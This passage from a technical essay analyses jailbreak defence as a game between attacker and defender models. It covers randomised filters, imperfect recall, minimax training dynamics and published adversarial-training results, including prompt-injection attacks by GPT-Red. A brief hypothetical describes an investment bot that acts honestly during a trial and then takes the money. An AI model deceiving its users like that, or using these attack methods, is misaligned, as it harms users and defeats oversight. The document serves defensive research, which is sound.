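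A language model can imitate a mixture without the extra random number, because it can read what it has already written. Suppose the mixture uses checkpoint $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$. A network that contains all the checkpoints reproduces the mixture exactly if it draws each new token $t$ after the text $s$ written so far with probability

$$\sum_k w_k(s)\,\pi_k(t\mid s),\qquad w_k(s)\propto\lambda_k\,\pi_k(s),$$

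leaving the prompt out of the notation. The weights shift towards the checkpoints that were more likely to have written $s$. If one checkpoint always opens with "Sorry" and refuses, and the other always opens with "Sure" and complies, the first word settles which of them the network imitates. Fixed weights would not reproduce the mixture, because the network could open with "Sorry" and then comply.

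The finished theorem shows that there are two large networks, one for each player, that no much smaller network can exploit by more than a small amount. To protect against opponents twice as large, the networks need roughly four times as many weights. If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, a network with ten billion weights can prevent opponents with about ten thousand weights from exploiting it by more than 0.1.

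The larger class may still have a gap of its own. A network twice the size of those on the quarter circle could imitate the coin toss and lose 0.5. But it could also learn other policies, perhaps including some that recognise both disguises, and the larger class may not contain all of their averages. Each increase in size adds the averages of the smaller networks, but not necessarily those of the new ones.

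### Does the theorem cover jailbreak losses?

The first step requires a payoff that is convex in one player's model and concave in the other's. The full theorem requires a bilinear payoff, one that is linear in each player's model when the other's is fixed. The expected loss in a single exchange is linear in the attacker's probabilities and in the defender's, so it meets both conditions.

In a longer conversation, the loss involves products of the defender's probabilities from different turns, so it is no longer linear in the separate replies. It is still linear in the probabilities of complete plans if the server draws one checkpoint at the start and keeps it for the whole conversation. A penalty for departing from a reference model, like those in the training systems of Liu, Wen and Paulus and their colleagues, is convex in the defender's policy but not linear. In a zero-sum game with such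 a penalty, the first step would still hold, but the theorem as stated would not apply.

Language models also don't meet the theorem's technical conditions. The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires the loss to change smoothly as the weights change. A network that represents a distribution must be built from rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, and its random input must be a single number. Gidel and colleagues think the restriction to one type of neuron is an artefact of the proof, but they leave extending the theorem to several random inputs as an open problem.

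They test the idea outside those conditions using Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their armies among several battlefields and the side with more troops wins each field. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a good player has to randomise. Their version has three battlefields, equal armies that the players can divide as finely as they like, and a smoothed score. Each player is a small network that turns 16 random numbers into a division of troops.

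They trained both networks by gradient steps over 40 runs and measured how much an opponent could win by responding optimally to 5,000 sampled divisions. This amount fell during training. The networks learned to avoid both even splits and putting everything on one field, each of which loses to an opponent who concentrates on two fields. A single network can thus learn to play a mixture, at least in a game this small, where the network has ample capacity.

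### Two attempts instead of one

These results all cover a single attempt, but a jailbreaker can usually try again. The defender must then choose between keeping the first checkpoint or filter drawn and drawing a new one for each attempt.

Suppose filter A blocks every attack from family 1 and none from family 2, while filter B does the reverse. The attacker makes two attempts from the same family and wins if either succeeds. If the defender tosses a fair coin for each query, both attempts fail only if the coin picks the right filter both times, so the loss is 0.75. If the defender tosses the coin once and keeps that filter for the account, the second attempt has the same result as the first, so the loss is 0.5.

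An attacker who may switch families reverses the comparison:

| | Same family twice | One attempt from each family |
|---|---|---|
| **New draw for each query** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **One draw kept for the account** | 0.5 | 1 |

If the defender keeps the same filter, it blocks only one family, so an attacker who tries both is certain to succeed. If the attacker is free to switch, no defender can guarantee a success probability below 0.75. Each of the four possible filter sequences stops exactly one of the four attack sequences, so an attacker who picks a sequence uniformly at random succeeds with probability 0.75 whatever the defender does.

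If a fraction $\phi$ of attackers repeat one family and the rest try both, a defender who keeps the draw loses $1-\phi/2$ on average. Keeping the draw is better than drawing again only if more than half of attackers repeat one family. Even then, an attacker who can open a second account gets a second draw.

The mixture of checkpoints has the same problem. Over two attempts, the even mixture of end networks loses 0.75 if the server draws a new network for each attempt, and 1 if the server keeps its first draw and the attacker tries both prompts. The best single network, at 45°, loses about 0.91, so the mixture is better only if the server draws again each time.

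*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the first column of the table for image classifiers. If a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks with every attempt unless $p$ is 1. A classifier that fixes its random choices in advance gives the same answer each time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating an attempt.

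Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the usual version became less accurate as the attacker resubmitted the same image, while a version that always added the same noise did not. They conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues view randomness more favourably, partly because they measure the chance of an error on a single attempt.

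Another of their experiments is closer to the second column, because the attacker adapts its input. It uses DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. The original classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly. Using the same noise every time lowered accuracy to 67 per cent, and alternating between two fixed noises raised it to 83. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the protection survives without randomness. But the 21-point drop is what one would expect if an adaptive attacker can exploit noise that stays the same. The drop could also mean that randomness only makes an attack harder to find, in which case a better search would narrow the difference.

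### A defender that forgets its draw

A server that draws a new filter for each query is playing a behavioural strategy, which randomises separately at each decision. A server that draws one filter and keeps it for the account is playing a mixed strategy, which picks a complete plan at random at the start. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who remembers everything it has seen and done. They can differ under imperfect recall, as they did for the defender that forgot which of two dangerous facts it had already revealed.

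The filter game has the same structure if the attacker must use the same family twice and the defender forgets its first draw. If the defender runs filter A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the two attempts, it blocks both attempts with probability $p_1p_2$ when the attacker uses family 1 and $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ when the attacker uses family 2. The smaller probability is at most $\tfrac14$, so the defender's smallest possible loss is again 0.75 if it moves first, compared with 0.5 if the attacker moves first.

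The game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. If the defender favoured one filter, the attacker would use the other family of attacks, and the defender would then want to switch. If both players chose between their options with equal probability, the defender would block a quarter of attacks but could block half by always running the same filter. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives an equivalent example, in which a footballer must pick the same side twice to get a penalty shot away but has forgotten the first choice when making the second. The example is a variation on a game from Wichardt's *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (2008), which first showed that such equilibria can fail to exist.

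An equilibrium exists with mixed strategies. The footballer chooses left twice or right twice with equal probability, and the defender keeps its first draw. *Imperfect-Recall Games* sets these strategies aside because they amount to a form of memory, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) does the same. This objection is weaker for a server operator, who can store the draw or recompute it for each query from the account number and a secret key.

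Whether memory helps the defender depends on the attacker. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, study players who, like this defender, forget only their own past actions. They prove that such a game has a behavioural equilibrium exactly when the same game with perfect memory has an equilibrium in which the player acts the same way in all the situations it could not tell apart without that memory. When the attacker must repeat a family, the defender with perfect memory needs to run filter A after A and filter B after B, so the condition fails. When the attacker may switch families, tossing a new coin is optimal whatever the first draw was, so the condition holds and the defender does no worse by forgetting.

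*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of memory as the ratio of a player's payoff with perfect recall to its payoff without it. If the defender commits first and its payoff is the share of attackers it stops, memory raises that share from a quarter to a half when the attacker must repeat a family, a ratio of 2. When the attacker may switch families, the share is a quarter with or without memory, so the ratio is 1.

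In general-sum games, memory can harm the player that has it. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that a customer can test in a free trial. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught. If it can tell, it would behave honestly in the trial and then take the money, so the customer, expecting this, never signs up. The harm comes from the bot's inability to commit. A Stackelberg player can commit to ignoring what it remembers, so memory never makes its best commitment worse.

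## What gradient training of attacker and defender finds

In the quarter-circle game, the 45° network is the best one to release, but the developer still has to find it. Training starts from an existing model and changes its weights in many small steps, each lowering the loss on recent attacks. If the attacker is also a network, its steps raise the loss. The final weights depend on the loss near the current weights and on how the developer times the two players' steps.

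### Local Nash and local minimax points

From here on, $x$ stands for the defender's weights and $y$ for the attacker's, as in the literature on optimisation, and $f(x,y)$ is the defender's loss. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by a small change in its own weights while the other's stay the same. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for adversarial training, where one player moves first. They propose the local minimax point instead. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is one if no small change to $y^*$ improves the attack on $x^*$ and if, for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, $x^*$ is a local minimum of

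$$g_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{|y-y^*|\le\varepsilon} f(x,y).$$

At a local minimax point, no small change to the defender's weights lowers its loss after the attacker's best small adjustment in reply. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse does not hold.

An example comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PŁ Condition for Stochastic Minimax Optimization*. The loss is

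$$f(x,y)=xy+x^3,\qquad -2\le y\le 2,$$

and we can let $x$ run from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$. The slope is $y+3x^2$ in the defender's direction and $x$ in the attacker's. Both are zero at the origin, so gradient training that started there would never move. This makes the origin stationary in the Nash sense. It is still not a local Nash equilibrium, because if the attacker stays at $y=0$ the loss is $x^3$, which the defender can lower by making $x$ slightly negative.

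If the attacker can respond, it picks $y=2$ when $x$ is positive and $y=-2$ when $x$ is negative, so the worst-case loss is $2|x|+x^3$. This loss has a V-shaped minimum at $x=0$, where its slope jumps from $-2$ to $2$. The origin is the defender's best commitment, but it isn't stationary in the Stackelberg sense, which requires a slope of zero. It is also a local minimax point, because $g_\varepsilon(x)=\varepsilon|x|+x^3$ has a local minimum there. Looking for zero slopes can therefore be misleading for both kinds of solution. Worst-case losses often have such kinks because the slope changes abruptly where the attacker switches from one attack to another, as it does at the 45° network.

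The best commitment may not even be part of a stationary pair. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the loss is $0.2xy-\cos y$. Let $y$ run from $-4$ to $4$. When $x=0$, the attacker's best attacks are $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, which both inflict a loss of 1. Moving $x$ in either direction makes one of them stronger, so $x=0$ is the defender's best commitment. But training only against $y=\pi$ would make $x$ negative, and training only against $y=-\pi$ would make it positive, so the defender has to train against both attacks to stay at $x=0$.

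### One step each, or a full search

Near the origin of the first example, the term $xy$ matters most, so take $f(x,y)=xy$ with the same limits on $y$. Suppose both players take steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x.$$

Each round multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the players spiral away from the solution until they reach the limits. If they alternate, with the attacker responding to the defender's new $x$, the quantity $x^2-\eta xy+y^2$ stays exactly constant, so for small steps they circle the origin without getting closer or further away.

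Now suppose the attacker searches for its best reply before every defender step. It finds $y=2$ or $y=-2$, and the defender moves $2\eta$ towards zero. Once near zero, the defender oscillates within $2\eta$ of the best commitment, and smaller steps keep it closer.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with this third method, if the loss is smooth and the attacker always finds a reply within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the defender approaches weights where the worst-case loss is nearly flat. Their definition of flatness allows for kinks in the worst-case loss. Their measure of the squared slope, averaged over $T$ steps, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ until it reaches a floor proportional to $\varepsilon$. The weights may still be far from the best commitment, because a flat spot need not be the lowest point. Finding the lowest point is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently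 in every case. For a language model, there is also no practical way to check that an attack is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

A full search takes a lot of compute, so a common compromise is to take a fixed number of attacker steps before each defender step. Liu, Li and colleagues note that this tends to work better in practice than single steps, though theorists have proved little about it. Their paper analyses a version that chooses at random which player moves next. This version converges to points that are stationary in both senses, provided that the attacker's gradient is large whenever its attack is far from the best one, which prevents it from getting stuck on a mediocre attack. It is doubtful that language models trained to write jailbreaks meet this condition, because they often settle on a few tactics.

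### When the attacker learns faster

Another way to approximate a full search is to give the attacker larger steps. Let the attacker learn $\gamma$ times as fast as the defender. For small steps, this is almost the same as taking $\gamma$ attacker steps for each defender step. Jin and colleagues use the loss

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

to illustrate a local minimax point that is not a local Nash equilibrium. If the attacker stays at $y=0$, the defender can lower its loss by moving away from $x=0$ in either direction. If the attacker responds, its best reply is $y=\tfrac52x$, which makes the loss $\tfrac{21}{4}x^2$, so the defender should stay at zero.

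With very small steps, the players' velocities are

$$\dot x=\frac{2x-5y}{\gamma},\qquad \dot y=5x-2y.$$

The defender's own term pushes the defender away from the origin at a rate of $2/\gamma$, while the attacker's term pulls the attacker back at a rate of 2. The pair spirals into the origin if $\gamma$ is above 1, circles it if $\gamma$ equals 1 and spirals outwards if $\gamma$ is below 1. Training therefore converges to the defender's best commitment only if the attacker learns faster than the defender.

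Jin and colleagues prove that in the limit of very large $\gamma$, the stable points of gradient training, which it returns to after a small disturbance, are the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. At any fixed $\gamma$, local Nash equilibria are stable if the loss curves strictly upward in the minimizing player's parameters and strictly downward in the maximizing player's. Other points may also be stable, and some local minimax points may not be.

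The theorem describes where training can settle but doesn't guarantee that it will. The players may keep circling, and some games have no local minimax point. The theorem also doesn't give a value of $\gamma$ that is large enough for a particular game, or show that a local solution is close to the best one.

The degenerate cases matter for jailbreak games. A point is degenerate if the loss has no curvature in some direction of the attacker's weights. When the attacker's weights are simply the probabilities of sending each prompt, the expected loss is linear in them, so it has no curvature. In the quarter-circle game, suppose the defender adjusts the angle $\theta$ and the attacker adjusts the probability $q$ of sending prompt 1. Near $\theta=45°$ and $q=\tfrac12$, small deviations $u$ in the angle (in radians) and $v$ in the probability change at the rates

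$$\dot u=\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2\,v\right),\qquad \dot v=-\sqrt2\,u.$$

The term $u/\sqrt2$ pushes the defender away from 45°, and nothing in the attacker's equation damps the motion. The pair therefore spirals outwards at every finite $\gamma$, though more slowly when the attacker is faster.

Penalising the attacker for departing from a reference model adds the missing curvature. If the reference attacker sends each prompt half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, as in Paulus and colleagues' experiments, the 45° solution becomes stable once the attacker learns about 1.8 times as fast as the defender.

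A full search finds the 45° network without a penalty. The attacker sends whichever prompt fails more often, and the defender takes small steps to lower that failure rate until the other prompt fails more often. Training the players in long alternating blocks can work badly. As Garrido-Merchán observes, a frozen opponent turns a game into an ordinary learning problem. If each player solves that problem completely in its turn, the defender goes back and forth between the two ends of the curve, as it did when the players took turns to best-respond.

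### How three jailbreak systems train

None of the three systems discussed earlier runs a full attacker search before each defender step, and they time their updates differently.

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues add the two roles' objectives together and update the model's weights with the sum. This is the closest of the three to simultaneous play, except that the two players share weights. Liu and colleagues found that they had to normalise each role's scores separately for one model to learn from opposite rewards. They trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a copy of the Llama model without its safety training. Their baselines include the original models and versions trained in only one role.

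In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues use separate attacker and defender models and update both in every iteration, because they consider alternating phases inefficient and potentially unstable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared the trained models with the original models, Self-RedTeam and a Llama model without safeguards.

In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues first teach the attacker 20 ways of rewriting requests. They then train the defender for a fixed number of steps against a frozen attacker, train the attacker against the frozen defender, and repeat. They use Qwen2.5-7B and 14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their baselines are the original models, Self-RedTeam and two defences that work while the model is answering.

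MAGIC looks most like a leader-follower method, but Wen and colleagues cast the attacker as the leader and use the frozen defender in place of the defender's best response. Each block of attacker training moves the attacker towards a best response to the current defender. How close it gets depends on the block's length, because the defender's next turn can start while the attacker is still improving.

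All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives percentages before and after training. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

| | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updates** | One model in both roles | Two models together | Two models in alternating blocks |
| **Full attacker best response** | No | No | No, though attacker blocks move towards one |
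| **Successful HarmBench jailbreaks** | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 |
| **Successful WildJailbreak attacks** | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 |
| **XSTest harmless requests answered** | 94.8 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| **AlpacaEval 2 win rate** | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 33.7 → 33.2 |

The columns are not directly comparable. They share a starting model, but its failure rate on the HarmBench jailbreaks ranges from 27.8 to 36.3 per cent, partly because the groups used different judges. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. each tested a Self-RedTeam model with their own judge and found their own system safer than Self-RedTeam. Neither group tested the other's system.

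Training reduced helpfulness slightly in Qwen2.5-7B and more in some other models. After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8, although it answered slightly more of XSTest's. MAGIC lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 38.1 to 31.0 per cent.

Self-RedTeam kept its models helpful by mixing ordinary conversations into training. Training without them lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent, while training with them raised it to 38.1 per cent. However, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time when the conversations were included, compared with 27.2 per cent when they were not. Some of the apparent difference in safety between systems may therefore come from how much safety each group gave up for better conversation.

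### Does the timing of updates matter?

No published study appears to compare a leader-follower update that uses a near-complete attacker search with a simultaneous update on the same jailbreak task. The results of the three systems cannot substitute for this comparison, because the systems also differ in their rewards, judges and initial attackers.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their system, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker and defender in turn, normally switching every ten steps. In one experiment they switched after every step instead, with the same task and the same total of 300 steps. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

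| Attack success, per cent | Switching every 10 steps | Switching every step |
|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 6.0 ± 1.8 |
| **WildJailbreak** | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 6.6 |
| **DAN** | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| **WildGuardTest** | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

Longer blocks did slightly better on average, but the differences were within the variation between runs. The experiment also compared two similar schedules and tested neither extreme, since ten steps are far short of a full attacker search and switching after every step is not quite simultaneous play.

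*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) varies the speed of learning to study why attackers lose variety. The attacker gets two updates for each defender update, and in one condition its learning rate is halved. Halving changes the rate by only a factor of two, whereas the theorem of Jin and colleagues concerns ratios that grow without limit.

The strength of the attacker seems to matter more than the length of the blocks. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded against the finished defender 32.1 per cent of the time on average, with wide variation between runs. In their main experiments, these attacks succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time against a defender trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker,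 and 31.7 per cent of the time against one trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

Other experiments freeze the attacker, so the defender learns a best response to one fixed way of attacking. In AdvGame, this raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent and barely changed the rate for HarmBench. In MAGIC, it lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 19.8 to 12.7 per cent, but also made the defender less helpful. The share of XSTest's harmless requests it answered fell from 94.5 to 81.2 per cent, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by about ten points. Training the attacker therefore made the defender safer in AdvGame and more helpful in MAGIC, so the effect depends on the rest of the system.

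Averaging the model weights had a larger effect than either. Paulus and colleagues generate their training examples with a moving average of each model's recent weights. When they used the current weights instead, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. They suspect that the average keeps each model from overreacting to recent changes. An effect this large could easily hide the effect of update order when systems are compared.

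### The training loss and the loss after release

A training curve shows the defender's loss against the attacker it is currently training with. If the defender commits to its weights, the relevant loss is against attackers that optimise afterwards, and this can differ from the loss on the curve even when training has converged.

Suppose the defender chooses $x$ to minimize the loss $x^2+5xy+y^2$, and the attacker chooses $y$ between $-1$ and $1$ to maximize it. This mirrors the example of Jin and colleagues, so the players settle at the origin if the defender learns faster than the attacker, and the training curve then shows a loss of 0. The defender's worst-case loss is $x^2+5|x|+1$, so $x=0$ is its best commitment. But once $x$ is fixed at 0, the loss is $y^2$, and an attacker can raise it to 1 by moving to $y=1$. The training curve understates the worst-case loss because the attacker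 learned too slowly to leave $y=0$, its worst choice when $x=0$.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks soon scored nearly perfectly in training, higher than the defender trained by self-play, but the self-play defender was safer on test prompts from other sources. For Qwen2.5-14B, with ordinary conversations mixed in for both defenders, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time against the self-play defender and 50.5 per cent against the one trained on fixed attacks.

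A declining attack success rate is also ambiguous, because the defender may have become stronger or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker narrowed to a few tactics even though the defender was also learning. Two methods for preserving variety did not solve the problem.

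Wen and colleagues tested attackers from several stages of training against defenders from several stages, and interpret the results as a game that gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. This is better evidence than a single curve because it includes mismatched opponents, but every attacker comes from the same training run. If that run never produced some kind of attack, the comparison cannot show whether the defenders are vulnerable to it. Usefully, each round of MAGIC ends with an attacker block, so the last attacker trains against the final defender, and its success rate is a rough estimate of the loss after commitment. Extending that block until the attacker stopped improving would give a better estimate.

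Attacks that researchers run against the finished model are closer to what a committed defender faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

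The three groups also ran automated attacks on their finished defenders. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rates in per cent were:

| | HarmBench's fixed jailbreaks | Most successful single-prompt attack | X-Teaming, over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liu and colleagues** | 16.1 | 33.6 | 80.0 |
| **Paulus and colleagues** | 4.7 | 25.3 | – |
| **Wen and colleagues** | 5.5 | 54.7 | 85.4 |

In every row, the fixed jailbreaks give the lowest figure. Some of the increase for Wen and colleagues may come from a change of judge, since even plain harmful requests succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time in the evaluation that produced the 54.7 per cent figure. The most successful attack on the AdvGame defender was GCG, which needs access to the weights and tends to produce unreadable text. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their training. PAIR and TAP, which produce readable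 prompts, succeeded 7.2 and 10 per cent of the time.

The highest figure in a row matters most to a Stackelberg or minimax defender. It is only a lower bound on the worst case, since there may be a stronger attack that nobody tried.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker of the same name that OpenAI has used. It specialises in prompt injection, placing instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model disobey its developer or user. OpenAI trained the attacker against many defender models, using about as much computing power as for the corresponding stage of a recent production model. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

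In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender and refine its attacks, and one that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the most robust defenders, so training the attacker worked better than having a frozen model search for attacks, at least with the amount of search they allowed.

GPT-5.6 was then trained using GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios that neither had trained on. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so it moved second. On average, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with a 4 per cent chance of success, would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

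The test also does not measure a full best response to GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red was trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against one fixed defender become especially good at attacking it, so an attacker trained on GPT-5.6 itself might succeed more often. However, the test left out the additional safeguards around a deployed model, so real attackers might succeed less often.
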